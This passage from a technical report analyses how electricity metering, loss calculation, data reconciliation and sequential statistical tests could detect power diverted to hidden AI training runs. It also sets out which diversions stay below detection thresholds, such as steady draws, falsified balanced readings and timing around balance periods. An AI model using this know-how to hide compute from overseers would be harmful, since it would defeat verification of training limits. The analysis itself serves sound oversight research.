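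*Runaway energy meters due to conducted electromagnetic interference*, another laboratory study, reports that three-phase meters deviated by more than +250% and by −46%. *Sensitivity of static energy meter reading errors* reports that gradually changing a dimmer's setting made one meter's reading vary from five times the energy used to almost zero. According to the University of Twente, the official check on a suspect meter would not reveal the problem because it does not include appliances of this kind.

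Critics objected that the loads were artificial. In response, van den Brom, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), in *EMC Testing of Electricity Meters Using Real-World and Artificial Current Waveforms*, recorded currents at real sites, including homes, a swimming pool, an ice cream parlour, a livestock farm and an electric-vehicle charging station. They then reproduced these currents in a laboratory to test 16 meters from six European countries. Their reference measurement was accurate to within 0.2% for every signal.

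Some of the recorded currents produced errors of several hundred percent, including in meters that had passed the existing interference tests. A few meters registered nothing for half an hour. The worst errors, up to 2,500%, came from single appliances drawing as little as 29 W. Other meters were barely affected, and the researchers found no simple rule for predicting which meters would be. Older meters and those with one type of current sensor tended to do worse, but there were exceptions.

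The study shows that the errors happen outside the laboratory, but it can't show how common they are. The researchers chose the recordings they expected to cause the most trouble, and 16 meters are too few to represent the millions in use. Errors were usually smaller for whole sites than for single appliances, because ordinary loads dilute the troublesome ones.

American tests have found smaller errors. Steiner, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *A NIST Testbed for Examining the Accuracy of Smart Meters*, tested eight meters at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement laboratory, using currents with peaks up to about ten times their effective value. Two meters from the same manufacturer were wrong by nearly 4%, while three showed no change beyond their normal 0.07% scatter. In a follow-up, *Testing Electric Utility Smart Meters with High Harmonic Current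 Waveforms*, Codere, Edwards and colleagues (2020) reported a worst error of about 3%. Meter design may explain part of the difference. Anand (2018), in *Evaluation of electronic energy meter measurement error*, notes that the choice of sensor, software and filtering affects the size and direction of the error.

Customer meters that read too low widen the gap between supplied and recorded energy and could cause a false alarm, while meters that read too high narrow it and could hide a real diversion. If 2% of the town's 15,000 meters over-read by an average of 300 W, they would add 90 kW to the recorded use, or 65 MWh a month, enough to hide the power use of about 70 H100s. Meters of the same model tend to fail in the same way, so a utility that installed one bad model everywhere would have a large common error.

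These experiments tested small meters, mostly with household loads, so they provide little evidence about the metering of a 1 GW campus. Servers do draw power through switching converters, but manufacturers generally design larger converters to draw a smooth current. The 2020 edition of the IEC standard added tests for rapidly changing loads and for disturbances between 2 and 150 kHz, which should exclude some of the worst meters. Van den Brom and colleagues argue that the existing tests miss the most harmful features, tall and steep current peaks.

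### More accurate instruments

Better meters alone would improve the balance only a little. On the 1 GW campus, replacing the class 0.2 meter with a class 0.1 meter lowers the minimum detectable diversion on the supply side from 6.6 MW to 5.7 MW, because the two transformers still contribute most of the error. Replacing the meter and both transformers with class 0.1 instruments lowers it to 3.3 MW.

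Correcting for known errors may be cheaper. If a laboratory finds that a current transformer reads 0.15% low, the utility can enter a correction in the meter, leaving mostly the uncertainty of the laboratory test. The Balancing and Settlement Code's *Code of Practice Four* (2012), which covers the meters used for payments in Britain's electricity market, sets accuracy limits for meters corrected this way, but the British contract rules forbid such corrections. Cutting each of the campus's three errors to within 0.05% would reduce the minimum detectable diversion to about 1.6 MW on the supply side.

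Power measurement could in principle be much more accurate. NIST has a reference system for electric power with an uncertainty of about 1.5 parts per million, more than a thousand times smaller than that of a class 0.2 meter. The same error on 1 GW would be 1.5 kW, little more than one H100 draws. But the NIST system measures a clean, single-frequency signal in a laboratory, while substation equipment has to measure thousands of amperes at high voltage in all weather.

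Some newer equipment runs on direct current, which has no power factor and so no error from timing. *Testing of DC Electricity Meters with Broadband Conducted Electromagnetic Disturbances* describes a system for testing meters at up to 1,500 volts and 600 amperes, or 0.9 MW, with a target uncertainty below 0.01% even when the current is distorted. Meters tested on it would have larger errors than the system, but they could still be much more accurate than today's meters.

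### Losses in lines and transformers

Technical losses are harder to determine precisely than metered flows, because an auditor has to calculate them. A wire turns some of the energy passing through it into heat at a rate of *I*²*R*, where *I* is the current and *R* is the wire's resistance, so doubling the current quadruples the loss.

A 33,000-volt line with three conductors, each with a resistance of 1 ohm, has a current of about 350 amperes in each conductor when it carries 20 MW at a power factor of 1. It loses 3 × 350² × 1 watts, or 0.37 MW, which is 1.8% of the power. At 10 MW it loses only 0.09 MW, or 0.9%.

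A utility therefore can't expect an accurate estimate of line losses from multiplying the energy it supplies by a fixed percentage, or from using the average load. If the line carries 20 MW for half of each day and 10 MW for the other half, the true average loss is 0.23 MW. Calculating the loss from the average load of 15 MW gives 0.21 MW, which is 10% too low.

Transformers add a second kind of loss. Their windings lose energy in proportion to the square of the current, as wires do, but their iron cores also lose energy as the supply magnetises them back and forth many times a second. This core loss is almost constant, even when nobody is using power. If the town has 2,000 small transformers with a core loss of 150 W each, they lose 0.3 MW around the clock, or 216 MWh a month. That is 13% of the 1,620 MWh that the engineers estimated for all losses.

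The most thorough way for utilities to calculate losses is with a computer model of the network. The model calculates the current in every part of the network from the length and type of each line, the transformers' data sheets and the customers' metered loads. With hourly readings from smart meters, it can calculate losses for each hour and avoid the averaging error.

Where a utility lacks hourly data, engineers often calculate the loss at the time of highest demand and multiply it by a "loss factor", the ratio of average loss to peak loss. They estimate that factor from the load factor, the ratio of average load to peak load. One common rule of thumb is

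loss factor = 0.3 × load factor + 0.7 × (load factor)²

The line above has a load factor of 0.75, so this rule gives a loss factor of 0.62, close to the true value of 0.625. Another version, with coefficients of 0.15 and 0.85, gives 0.59 and underestimates the losses by more than 5%.

Other inputs can cause similar errors even in a detailed model. The resistance of aluminium and copper rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so a conductor that is 25 degrees hotter than assumed loses about 10% more. Losses vary with the inverse square of the power factor, so a line with a power factor of 0.90 instead of 0.95 loses 11% more for the same useful power. Records can be wrong about the type of buried cable. Some of these errors cancel, but others, such as those from applying a standard temperature to every line, affect the whole network in the same direction.

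Published loss rates are a poor substitute for these calculations. The EIA calculates its 5% average for the United States by subtracting use from supply, so the figure includes any power taken before the meter. The flat 7% that the EIA once assumed would be far too high today. Applying a national rate to a single town or region adds more error, because a dense city loses a smaller share of its power than a rural area with long lines.

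Diversion also increases line losses. Because resistive losses rise with the square of the load, each extra megawatt adds about twice the average loss per megawatt. In a network with resistive losses of 4%, a tap of 1 MW adds about 0.08 MW to the losses. If engineers calculate losses from customers' metered loads, the gap grows by 1.08 MW, which makes the diversion slightly easier to detect. If they estimate losses as a fixed percentage of supply, the estimate rises with the diverted power and hides a few percent of it.

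It is now possible to build the town's σ from its parts. Suppose the substation has class 0.2 instruments like those on the campus, the customers' meters are as described above, and the engineers know the losses to within a tenth, as one standard deviation:

| Part of the balance | Monthly amount | Relative error | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation metering | 36,000 MWh | 0.2% | 72 MWh |
| Customers' meters, common error | 34,100 MWh | 0.2% | 68 MWh |
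| Customers' meters, individual errors | 34,100 MWh | 0.008% | 3 MWh |
| Technical losses | 1,620 MWh | 10% | 162 MWh |
| Combined | | | 190 MWh |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which is close to the 200 MWh assumed earlier. Losses make up less than 5% of the town's energy but contribute almost three-quarters of the variance.

To detect a run of 10²⁴ operations from one month's balance, the auditor would need a σ of about 82 MWh, which would require both better meters and a better estimate of losses. The meters alone contribute 99 MWh. Even with perfect meters, the engineers would have to know the losses to within about 5%, twice as precisely as they do here.

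### A 10 GW network

Losses matter even more in absolute terms on a large network. One that carries 10 GW, enough for a medium-sized country, might lose 5% of it, or 500 MW. If its engineers know the losses to within a tenth, σ from losses alone is 50 MW. Even with perfect meters, the minimum detectable diversion would then be about 165 MW, enough to power some 127,000 H100s.

Meter error raises the minimum detectable diversion only a little. If the supply and use sides each have a common error of 0.2%, each contributes 20 MW, and σ rises to √(50² + 20² + 20²), or 57 MW. The minimum detectable diversion is then 189 MW. Perfect meters would be expensive and would lower it by only 24 MW.

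With perfect meters, this network's auditor would easily detect the 380 MW needed to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. Drawing 130 MW, the power that corresponds to Aguirre's cap on computing speed, would raise an alarm about 83% of the time. Drawing the 13 MW that corresponds to Miotti and colleagues' cap would raise one about 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. A run of 10²⁵ operations in the same time would draw 3.8 MW and be undetectable.

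The result is proportional to the uncertainty in the losses, which is assumed to be a tenth. An auditor who knew the losses only to within a fifth could miss 329 MW. One who knew them to within a twentieth could detect 82 MW with perfect meters, or 124 MW with the meters described above. The meters would then contribute slightly more error than the losses, so buying better ones would start to be worthwhile.

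Metering both ends of a line is a poor way to measure its loss if the line is efficient. If a line carries 1,000 MW and loses 1%, or 10 MW, independent errors of 0.2% at each end make the measured loss uncertain by 2.8 MW. A calculation accurate to within 10% of the loss would be uncertain by only 1 MW. With these figures, metering both ends is more accurate than calculation only where a line loses more than about 2.8% of its power. The measured loss would also include any power taken between the two meters, so it could not replace an independent calculation on a line that someone might have tapped.

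## Reconciling meters that check one another

Meters at both ends of a line give two readings of nearly the same flow, and process plants and power grids contain many such overlaps. A refinery may meter the oil that enters a tank and every stream that leaves it. If the amount of oil in the tank stays constant, the inflow should equal the total outflow. If it doesn't, either a reading is wrong or some oil left by a route without a meter.

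Engineers have used these overlaps since the mid-1960s to correct readings and find broken instruments, a practice they call data reconciliation. *Gross Error Detection* (Corbett, Sibbald and colleagues, 2015) mentions its use in the chemical, power, and oil and gas industries, and Mathebula studied it in power stations in *Application of Process Data Reconciliation in Power Plants* (2016). Overlapping meters can help an energy auditor find out where power is going missing as well as how much.

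### Adjusting the readings

Suppose a substation receives power through one metered line and sends it out through three metered feeders, A, B and C. The supply meter reads 1,000 MW, and the feeder meters read 400, 350 and 245 MW, a total of 995 MW. Losses inside the substation are negligible, so the supply should equal the sum of the feeders. Any three flows therefore determine the fourth, so there are four readings of only three unknowns.

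If each meter has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2%, like the metering on the 1 GW campus, the standard deviations are 2.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.49 MW. The balance then has a standard deviation of 2.32 MW, so the 5 MW gap is 2.16 standard deviations. Meter error alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3% of the time, so the gap is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

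Data reconciliation replaces the readings with adjusted values that balance exactly and stay as close as possible to what the meters recorded. If *y* is a reading, *x* its adjusted value and σ the meter's standard deviation, the method chooses the values of *x* that minimise the sum of

(*y* − *x*)² / σ²

over all the meters. Dividing by σ² means that moving an accurate meter's reading costs more than moving an inaccurate one's. Engineers call this weighted least squares. With a single balance, each meter takes a share of the gap equal to its share of the total variance:

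| Meter | Reading (MW) | Variance (MW²) | Adjustment (MW) | Adjusted value (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 1,000 | 4.00 | −3.7 | 996.3 |
| Feeder A | 400 | 0.64 | +0.6 | 400.6 |
| Feeder B | 350 | 0.49 | +0.5 | 350.5 |
| Feeder C | 245 | 0.24 | +0.2 | 245.2 |

The supply meter has 74% of the variance, so it takes 3.7 of the 5 MW.

The same method works for a whole network. Let *A* be a table with a row for each balance and a column for each meter, containing +1 if the meter measures a flow into that point, −1 if it measures a flow out, and 0 otherwise. If *V* holds the variances of the meters, the imbalances are *r* = *Ay* and the adjusted readings are

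*x* = *y* − *VA*ᵀ(*AVA*ᵀ)⁻¹*r*

The matrix *AVA*ᵀ holds the variances of the imbalances and the covariances between them. The covariances arise because a meter on a line between two substations affects the balances of both.

If no power is missing, the adjusted figures are more accurate than the raw ones. The standard deviation of the supply figure falls from 2.0 to 1.0 MW, because the feeder meters also give information about the same flow. But the method assumes that all differences come from ordinary meter error. If someone were drawing 5 MW through an unmetered cable, the true supply would be about 1,000 MW and the adjusted figure would be 3.7 MW too low. The adjusted accounts would still balance, even though the cable was powering about 3,800 H100s.

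The remaining 1.3 MW would be added to the feeder readings, so the districts those feeders serve would appear to have received slightly more power than they did, and their energy balances would show small losses that never happened. An auditor should therefore ask for both the raw readings and the adjustments, since the adjusted values alone cannot reveal a loss. A supply meter that needed a downward correction of about 3.7 MW every day would deserve an investigation.

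### Tests for a gross error

Engineers call a measurement error a gross error when it is too large to be part of a meter's ordinary variation. According to Corbett and colleagues, the usual causes are meters that are miscalibrated, damaged, fouled or running outside their certified range. An unmetered cable upsets the energy balance in the same way, so tests for gross errors can also detect theft.

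The *global test* combines all the imbalances in a network into a single number,

γ = *r*ᵀ(*AVA*ᵀ)⁻¹*r*

When only ordinary errors are present, γ follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are balances. With one balance, γ is the squared gap divided by its variance. For the substation, that is 25/5.37, or 4.66, which as before is significant at the 5% level (threshold 3.84) but not at the 1% level (threshold 6.63). A high γ shows that something is wrong somewhere in the network but not where.

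The global test also becomes less sensitive to a single theft as the network grows. Oracle's *Bad Data Detection*, a guide to software for electric utilities, gives an example with 500 degrees of freedom and a threshold of about 553. When nothing is wrong, γ has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 32, so a modest theft at one substation is hard to distinguish from normal variation. A single theft would have to be nearly 11 times the standard deviation of the local imbalance to be caught 95% of the time. At the four-meter substation that is about 25 MW, whereas a one-sided test of that substation alone has a minimum detectable diversion of 7.6 MW.

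The *nodal test* examines each balance separately, dividing the imbalance at each point (or node) by its standard deviation. It can show which substation has a problem, and an auditor can run it before adjusting anything. Testing many nodes produces more false alarms, so the threshold has to rise. To keep the overall false alarm rate at α across *m* independent tests, each test should use a rate of

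β = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*m*)

With 500 nodes and an overall false-alarm rate α of 5%, the false-alarm rate β for each node's test is about 0.01%. This raises the minimum detectable diversion at a known node from 3.29 to about 5.4 sigma, or 12.4 MW at the substation, which is half the minimum for the global test.

The *measurement test* checks each meter by dividing its adjustment by the standard deviation that adjustment would have if nothing were wrong. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024), a study of oil and gas production, describes the test as simple, quick to compute and able to locate errors, but known for false positives. A large error in one meter also changes its neighbours' adjusted values, so sound meters can fail the test. At the four-meter substation, the test cannot single out a meter because all four have the same score, 2.16. The supply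 meter has the largest adjustment, but the standard deviation of that adjustment is larger in the same proportion.

The *generalised likelihood ratio test*, or GLR, compares explanations. For each possible fault, it calculates how much better the readings fit if that fault exists than if nothing is wrong. Each fault has a pattern *f*, the imbalances that one megawatt of it would cause. The test statistic is

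*T* = *d*²/*C*, where *d* = *f*ᵀ(*AVA*ᵀ)⁻¹*r* and *C* = *f*ᵀ(*AVA*ᵀ)⁻¹*f*

and *d*/*C* estimates the size of the fault. If the meters' errors are independent, *T* for a meter is just the square of its score in the measurement test. The advantage of the GLR is that the fault need not be in a meter. Corbett and colleagues note that it can also look for unknown leaks, and an undisclosed cable is a leak.

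### Using a second balance to locate the fault

Now suppose feeder A runs to a smaller substation, which sends the power on through two metered lines, and that losses along the way are negligible. The meters on those two lines read 250 and 155 MW, a total of 405 MW, but the meter on feeder A reads only 400 MW.

The nodal test gives an imbalance of +5 MW, or 2.16 sigma, at the large substation and −5 MW, or 5.0 sigma, at the small one. The global statistic is 26.0, far above its 5% threshold of 5.99 for two balances. The GLR results are:

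| Possible fault | Estimated size | GLR statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Feeder A's meter | reads 5.0 MW low | 26.0 |
| Either outgoing meter at the small substation | reads 4.4 MW high | 21.3 |
| Supply meter | reads 1.8 MW high | 0.6 |
| Feeder B's or C's meter | reads 1.8 MW low | 0.6 |
| Unmetered cable at the large substation | takes 1.8 MW | 0.6 |

The threshold for six meters at an overall 5% level is 6.9. A 5 MW error in feeder A's meter explains both imbalances, and it makes the readings about ten times more likely than an error in one of the small substation's outgoing meters would. The possible theft at the large substation is therefore probably a bad meter.

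If the small substation's meters had added up to 400 MW, its balance would have closed, ruling out feeder A's meter as the source of the error. The large substation would still have a 5 MW gap, and four explanations would fit it equally well: a supply meter reading high, feeder B's meter reading low, feeder C's meter reading low, or an unmetered cable. All four cause the same pattern of imbalances and have the same statistic, 5.0, so no test on these readings could tell them apart.

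### Redundancy and its limits

Redundancy is the number of readings beyond those needed to determine every flow. The four-meter substation has a redundancy of one, which is enough to reveal that something is wrong but not which meter is responsible.

If feeder C had no meter, the redundancy would be zero. The auditor would calculate feeder C's flow by subtraction as 250 MW, so the balance would close whatever the other three meters read. Those three meters would be non-redundant, meaning that losing any one of them would leave some flow unknown. No test can find an error in a non-redundant meter, so a theft of 5 MW at the substation would appear in the accounts as consumption on feeder C.

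With a second, independent meter on every line, the substation would have eight readings for three unknown flows, a redundancy of five. A faulty meter's reading would differ from that of the other meter on its line. If every pair matched but the balance still didn't close, the remaining explanation would be an unmetered cable or an error common to both meters of a pair. Averaging each pair would also lower the minimum detectable diversion from 7.6 to 5.4 MW.

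The calculation assumes independent errors. If half of each meter's variance instead came from an error common to all four, that error would inflate the supply and feeder readings alike and almost cancel in the balance. The gap would then be 3.05 sigma, suspicious even at the 1% level. If the three feeder meters instead shared all their error with one another but none with the supply meter, the gap would be 1.77 sigma, below the two-sided 5% threshold. An auditor who doesn't know how the meters' errors are related therefore can't say with much confidence whether the 5 MW is unusual.

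Identifying two faulty meters takes more redundancy than identifying one. Salehi Dobakhshari, Terzija and Azizi (2022), in *Normalized Deleted Residual Test for Identifying Interacting Bad Data*, compare the problem to fitting a straight line through four points when two of them are wrong. Any two points lie exactly on some line, so a fifth point is needed to tell which two to discard.

### Detection rates in process plants

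In an early simulation of a pipe network with 32 nodes and 61 streams, reconciliation cut the total absolute error in the flows by 42% to 60% in three cases, according to the consulting firm Greg Stanley and Associates. The three cases had meters on 36, 50 and all 61 of the streams. A test based on the nodal imbalances seemed effective for errors of 20% or more. An auditor looking for hidden computing would need to detect much smaller errors, because 20% of a 400 MW feeder is 80 MW.

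Corbett and colleagues measured detection rates more systematically for an oil company, Maersk. Their basic example has three imaginary fields that send oil and gas through a shared plant, with one balance for oil and one for gas. The meter uncertainties, given as two standard deviations, are 5% for oil from the fields, 10% for gas from the fields, and 1% for the exported oil and gas. They ran 100,000 random trials without a gross error to count false alarms, then another 100,000 in which one randomly chosen meter had an error of 5 to 10 times its standard deviation.

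| Test | False alarms | Errors detected | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global test | 4.8% | 66% | 99.5% | 18% |
| GLR test | 0.6% | 56% | 98.5% | 7% |

In the same tests, the industry's usual check, which raises an alarm when the ratio of exported to incoming product differs from 1 by more than 10%, produced almost no false alarms. But it detected only 5.5% of all the errors when applied to oil and 23% when applied to gas. This is partly because each ratio responds only to errors in its own product, but the larger problem is that the 10% margin is not based on the accuracy of the meters.

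The best case in the table is the gas meter on the largest field, and the worst is the meter on exported gas. The export meter is so accurate that an error of 5 to 10 standard deviations is only 30 to 60 tonnes out of 1,200, while the field meters give the gas balance a standard deviation of 38 tonnes. A gas leak of 30 to 60 tonnes would upset the balance by the same amount, so these tests would usually miss a loss of up to 5% of the plant's gas. As at the four-meter substation, each meter also appears in only one balance, so the GLR could distinguish a fault in an oil meter from one in a gas meter but could not identify which oil meter was at fault.

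The second simulation modeled Global Producer III, a vessel that processes the output of three North Sea fields, using 21 measured or estimated quantities. The global test detected 54% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 6%, and the GLR detected 42% with a false alarm rate of 0.6%. The global test detected between 81% and 96% of errors in the meters on two wells in one field, but only 22% of those in the exported oil meter. The fixed 10% check performed even worse than on the imaginary fields, with false alarm rates of up to 94% for some quantities.

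These rates are probably optimistic because the simulated errors came from the same normal distributions that the tests assume, and each trial contained at most one gross error. Corbett and colleagues also applied the global test and the GLR to the vessel's real data from March to May 2015. On all but one of the days flagged by the global test, the vessel was starting up or shutting down, which breaks the assumption of steady flow. They attributed the remaining day to a false alarm. Nobody knew which meters, if any, were faulty during those months, so the exercise gives no detection rate for real errors.

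Repeating a test over time can find smaller errors. In a simulated wastewater plant, Schoenenberger (2015) found that charts accumulating imbalances from one reading to the next had much more statistical power than a single global test.

### State estimation on power grids

Grid operators use a version of data reconciliation called state estimation. The "state" of a grid is the voltage at every substation and how far each voltage runs ahead of or behind the others in its cycle. The flows on the grid depend on these quantities. By the early 1970s engineers had found that calculating the state from every available reading often failed, because the readings contradicted one another slightly. They therefore used weighted least squares to find the state that best fitted the readings. The laws of electricity provide many more equations than a simple balance does, so a meter on one line can help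 to check a meter on another.

The procedure for finding bad readings is largely standard. A chi-square test first checks whether the readings as a whole fit the estimated state. If they don't, the software subtracts the value calculated from that state from each reading and divides the difference, called the residual, by its standard deviation. The reading with the largest *normalised residual* is the suspect. If that residual exceeds a threshold, which Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues put at 3, the software removes the reading and estimates the state again, repeating this until no normalised residual exceeds the threshold. The software can also keep the reading and subtract its estimated error, as *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes.

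At the four-meter substation, every normalised residual is 2.16, so this procedure would remove nothing.

Residual testing works well on a single obvious fault. JuliaGrid's *Bad Data Analysis*, from the documentation for a power-system software package, gives an example with three substations and seven instruments. Two of the instruments measure power at the same substation but give very different readings. The chi-square statistic is about 70,000 against a threshold of 10, and the largest normalised residual, 261, belongs to the faulty wattmeter. After the software removes that meter, the largest remaining residual is 1.1.

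When only one reading is bad and the others are accurate, no other reading can have a larger normalised residual. This guarantee fails with several bad readings, so the test does not extend to that case. *PSSE Redux* (2017), a review of state estimation, notes this limit and adds that searching for the best set of readings to discard becomes computationally impractical as the number of suspects grows. Carvalho and Bretas, engineers at the University of São Paulo, wrote a program to show that the test often fails.

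Meter errors that are consistent with each other cause the most trouble. Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues give an example with three substations and six meters. Two meters at substation 3, one on a line and one measuring the power the substation uses, are wrong by the same amount, so the power balance there still holds. The largest normalised residual, 5.8, belongs to an accurate meter at the other end of the line, while the two faulty meters score 5.6 and 2.8. The largest-residual test would therefore discard the accurate reading and keep both faulty ones. They also cite an earlier analysis, which found that the test flags an accurate third meter for 10% of all possible errors in two related meters.

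The remedy is to leave out each suspect meter in turn and recalculate the residuals of the others. With the second faulty meter removed, the first one's score rises to 7.7, the highest of all, which identifies it as faulty. The method was tried on a standard 30-substation test grid in several cases where the usual test goes wrong. In one, faulty meters recorded zero on a line carrying 177 MW and at a substation supplying 261 MW. The usual procedure began by removing three accurate readings. The new one identified the faulty pair from the start, but took 33 seconds instead of 13.

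These cases show that the new method can work, but not how often, because the researchers chose cases on which the usual test fails. The new method also failed when they removed the meters on a neighbouring line, which left half the readings in the area wrong. With so little redundancy, no method can identify the correct half.

False readings that satisfy the balance equations pass all these tests, whether a fault or a person produced them, so an auditor needs some meters that are outside the control of anyone who might divert power.

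Operators set their tolerances to run the grid safely, and these are much wider than an auditor would want. ERCOT, which operates the grid that covers most of Texas, provides for a form of nodal test in its *State Estimator and Telemetry Standards* (2017). It raises an alarm when the flows around a substation's connection point fail to balance by more than 5 MW or 5% of the rating of the largest line there, whichever is greater. If the largest line at the four-meter substation were rated at 1,000 MW, the alarm threshold would be 50 MW, which is almost 22 sigma and enough to power 38,000 H100s. ERCOT's *State Estimator Standards* (2006) were similarly loose. Even on the lines responsible for most of the cost of congestion, the telemetered and estimated flows only had to agree within 3% of the line's emergency rating in 95% of samples, which is 30 MW on a line rated at 1,000 MW.

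The readings themselves allow a much tighter test. With 0.2% errors, a one-sided 5% test at the four-meter substation has an alarm threshold of 3.8 MW. A 10²⁵ FLOP training run lasting 100 days on H100s would draw about that much power, so each test would have an even chance of catching it.

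## Testing the balance over time

An auditor with an even chance of catching a diversion today can test again tomorrow. If all the errors were random, repeated testing would eventually reveal any diversion that went on long enough. Systematic errors prevent this because they accumulate day after day, just as the missing energy does.

### What a longer balance gains

Take a flow of 1 GW (1,000 MW) into some area. Suppose each day's balance has a random error of 0.3%, or 3 MW, and a systematic error of 0.1%, or 1 MW, both as standard deviations. The systematic figure is about what a full set of class 0.1 instruments would give. Averaged over *n* days, the balance has a standard deviation of

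σ = √(3²/*n* + 1²) MW

and the minimum detectable diversion is 3.29 times that:

| Days in the balance | Minimum detectable power | Minimum detectable energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 MW | 250 MWh |
| 10 | 4.5 MW | 1,090 MWh |
| 30 | 3.8 MW | 2,700 MWh |
| 100 | 3.4 MW | 8,240 MWh |
| 365 | 3.3 MW | 29,200 MWh |

Lengthening the balance period improves detection mostly in the first month. A one-day test would detect a training run of 10²⁵ operations that draws 3.8 MW for 100 days about a third of the time, but a 30-day balance would detect it with 95% probability. After that, systematic error dominates, and a longer balance cannot bring the smallest load detectable with 95% probability below 3.3 MW.

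In the energy column, the smallest detectable diversion rises as the balance covers a longer period, which favours a violator who spreads the run's 9,000 MWh over more time. A balance covering the whole run would detect a 100-day run about 98% of the time, but a year-long run at 1 MW only about a quarter of the time.

### Abrupt and protracted diversion

Nuclear inspectors distinguish abrupt diversion, which happens within one or a few balance periods, from protracted diversion, which is spread over many. A thief could steal 8 kg of plutonium in a day, but nobody could finish a hidden training run of 10²⁵ operations that fast, because it would take about 290,000 H100s and 380 MW. Hidden training is therefore protracted, although it may start abruptly.

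Frequent balances are the obvious way to detect abrupt losses. In *near-real-time accounting*, a nuclear plant closes its balance every few days, a schedule similar to the weekly inventories that Miller considered for Rokkasho. A utility with hourly meter readings can do the same easily, since it has no inventory to take.

Testing every day, like testing many substations at once, requires a higher threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the year at 5%, each daily test can have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.014%, which raises the threshold from 1.645σ to 3.63σ. For the 1 GW flow, this raises the minimum diversion detectable in a single day from 10.4 to 16.7 MW.

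According to *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, one yearly test is more likely than frequent tests to detect a slow loss of material over a year, but frequent tests are far better at detecting a loss that happens in a day. The paper reports general agreement that near-real-time accounting is worth having because it gives up only a little sensitivity to slow losses. It also shortens the time to detection, which can be long. For example, a leak at Britain's THORP reprocessing plant went unnoticed for months.

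### Why subdividing does not catch a slow diversion

When a loss is spread over a year in an unknown pattern, a single annual balance guarantees at least as high a detection probability as any combination of shorter balances, such as 12 monthly ones, at the same overall false alarm rate. *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (Avenhaus and Jaech, 1981) examined this question for nuclear plants.

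*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence of Balance Periods* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) treats the problem as a contest between an auditor and a diverter. Let **x** be the list of balances, Σ their covariance matrix, and **m** the list of amounts lost in each period, with total *M*. If the auditor knew **m**, the most powerful test would sum the balances with weights Σ⁻¹**m**. But the auditor doesn't know **m**, so a careful diverter picks the **m** that even the best test is least likely to detect.

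In that pattern, the loss in each period is proportional to the sum of the period's row in Σ, so **m** is proportional to Σ**e**, where **e** is a list of ones. Putting this into the formula for the weights gives Σ⁻¹Σ**e** = **e**, so all the weights are equal. The best test against the worst pattern therefore adds up the balances, which gives the same result as closing the books once at the end.

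The chance that a test of the total detects a loss depends only on *M*, not on how the diverter spreads the loss over time. No other test can guarantee the auditor a better chance, because the diverter can choose a pattern that limits every other test to at most the same chance.

On the 1 GW flow, every row of Σ has the same sum, so the hardest diversion pattern to detect is a steady draw on every day of the period. A cluster of chips that never switches off draws power this way.

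The result is a guarantee about the worst case. An auditor who knew the diversion pattern could do better by giving more weight to the right periods, and some patterns are easier to detect with short balances. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, part of the documentation for a safeguards software package, notes that the result does not apply to abrupt losses. According to the same document, Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors, and Burr and Hamada later showed that the result also holds with systematic errors. Their paper, *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013), compares a yearly test of the total with more frequent tests, with both kinds of error. This is expected, because the algebra above holds for any Σ, including one with large covariances from a meter that always reads high.

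The same argument applies across locations. Suppose four areas take 250 MW each through separate supply points, with independent errors of the same relative size as before. A one-day balance has a σ of 0.79 MW for each area and 1.58 MW for all four together, so a test on the total can detect 5.2 MW. If someone takes 1.3 MW from each area, four separate tests with a combined false alarm rate of 5% will raise an alarm only 73% of the time, compared with 95% for the test on the total. If all the diverted power comes from one area, the separate tests are more sensitive, because they can detect about 3.1 MW there.

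Balances over smaller areas and shorter periods can raise an alarm sooner and narrow down its source. An alarm on one area's balance for last Tuesday is much easier to investigate than an alarm on a region's balance for last year. An auditor could reasonably test both small and large balances, as long as the thresholds keep the combined false alarm rate at 5%.

### Running totals and Page's test

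A test on the total for a fixed year still gives no result until December, and a diverter can time the diversion around the year-end. Burr and colleagues give the example of a plant that diverts half a significant quantity in one year and half in the next, which lowers the chance of detection in each year but makes the diversion take longer. On the 1 GW flow, a 100-day run at 3.8 MW split evenly between two 100-day balances adds an average of only 1.9 MW to each. Each balance then has a 57% chance of detecting the run, and the second adds little to the overall chance because the same systematic error affects both.

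The simplest sequential test keeps a running total. *Cumulative MUF* (CUMUF) after period *i* is the sum of all the balances so far:

CUMUF*ᵢ* = MUF₁ + MUF₂ + … + MUF*ᵢ*

After every period, the auditor compares this total with that period's threshold. The thresholds rise as errors accumulate, and the auditor can use simulation to set them so that the chance of any false alarm during the year is 5%. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, says that the running total is good at finding protracted losses that begin early and worse at finding those that begin late. By the time a late loss begins, the total already includes months of accumulated error.

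*Page's test*, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories, deals with late losses by forgetting the quiet past. It works on balances that the auditor has divided by their standard deviation, *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on:

*Pᵢ* = max(*Pᵢ*₋₁ + *yᵢ* − *k*, 0)

Each period the auditor adds the new balance to a running score, subtracts an allowance *k*, and resets the score to zero if it is negative. The alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold *h*. With *k* = 0.5 and five daily values of 0.8, −0.4, 1.6, 1.1 and 2.0, the score is 0.3, 0, 1.1, 1.7 and 3.2. The low value on the second day reset the score to zero, and the three high values that followed raised it each day.

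The allowance *k* determines which losses the test detects best. It is usually set to half the loss to be detected, measured in standard deviations. The tolerable false alarm rate then determines the threshold *h*. For *k* = 0.5 and daily tests, a standard approximation gives an *h* of about 7 for a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year.

Without the systematic error, the daily σ on the 1 GW flow would be 3 MW, and Page's test with these settings would catch the 3.8 MW run after about 10 days on average. Testing each day separately, with the same yearly false alarm rate, would take about 110 days on average, which is longer than the 100-day run.

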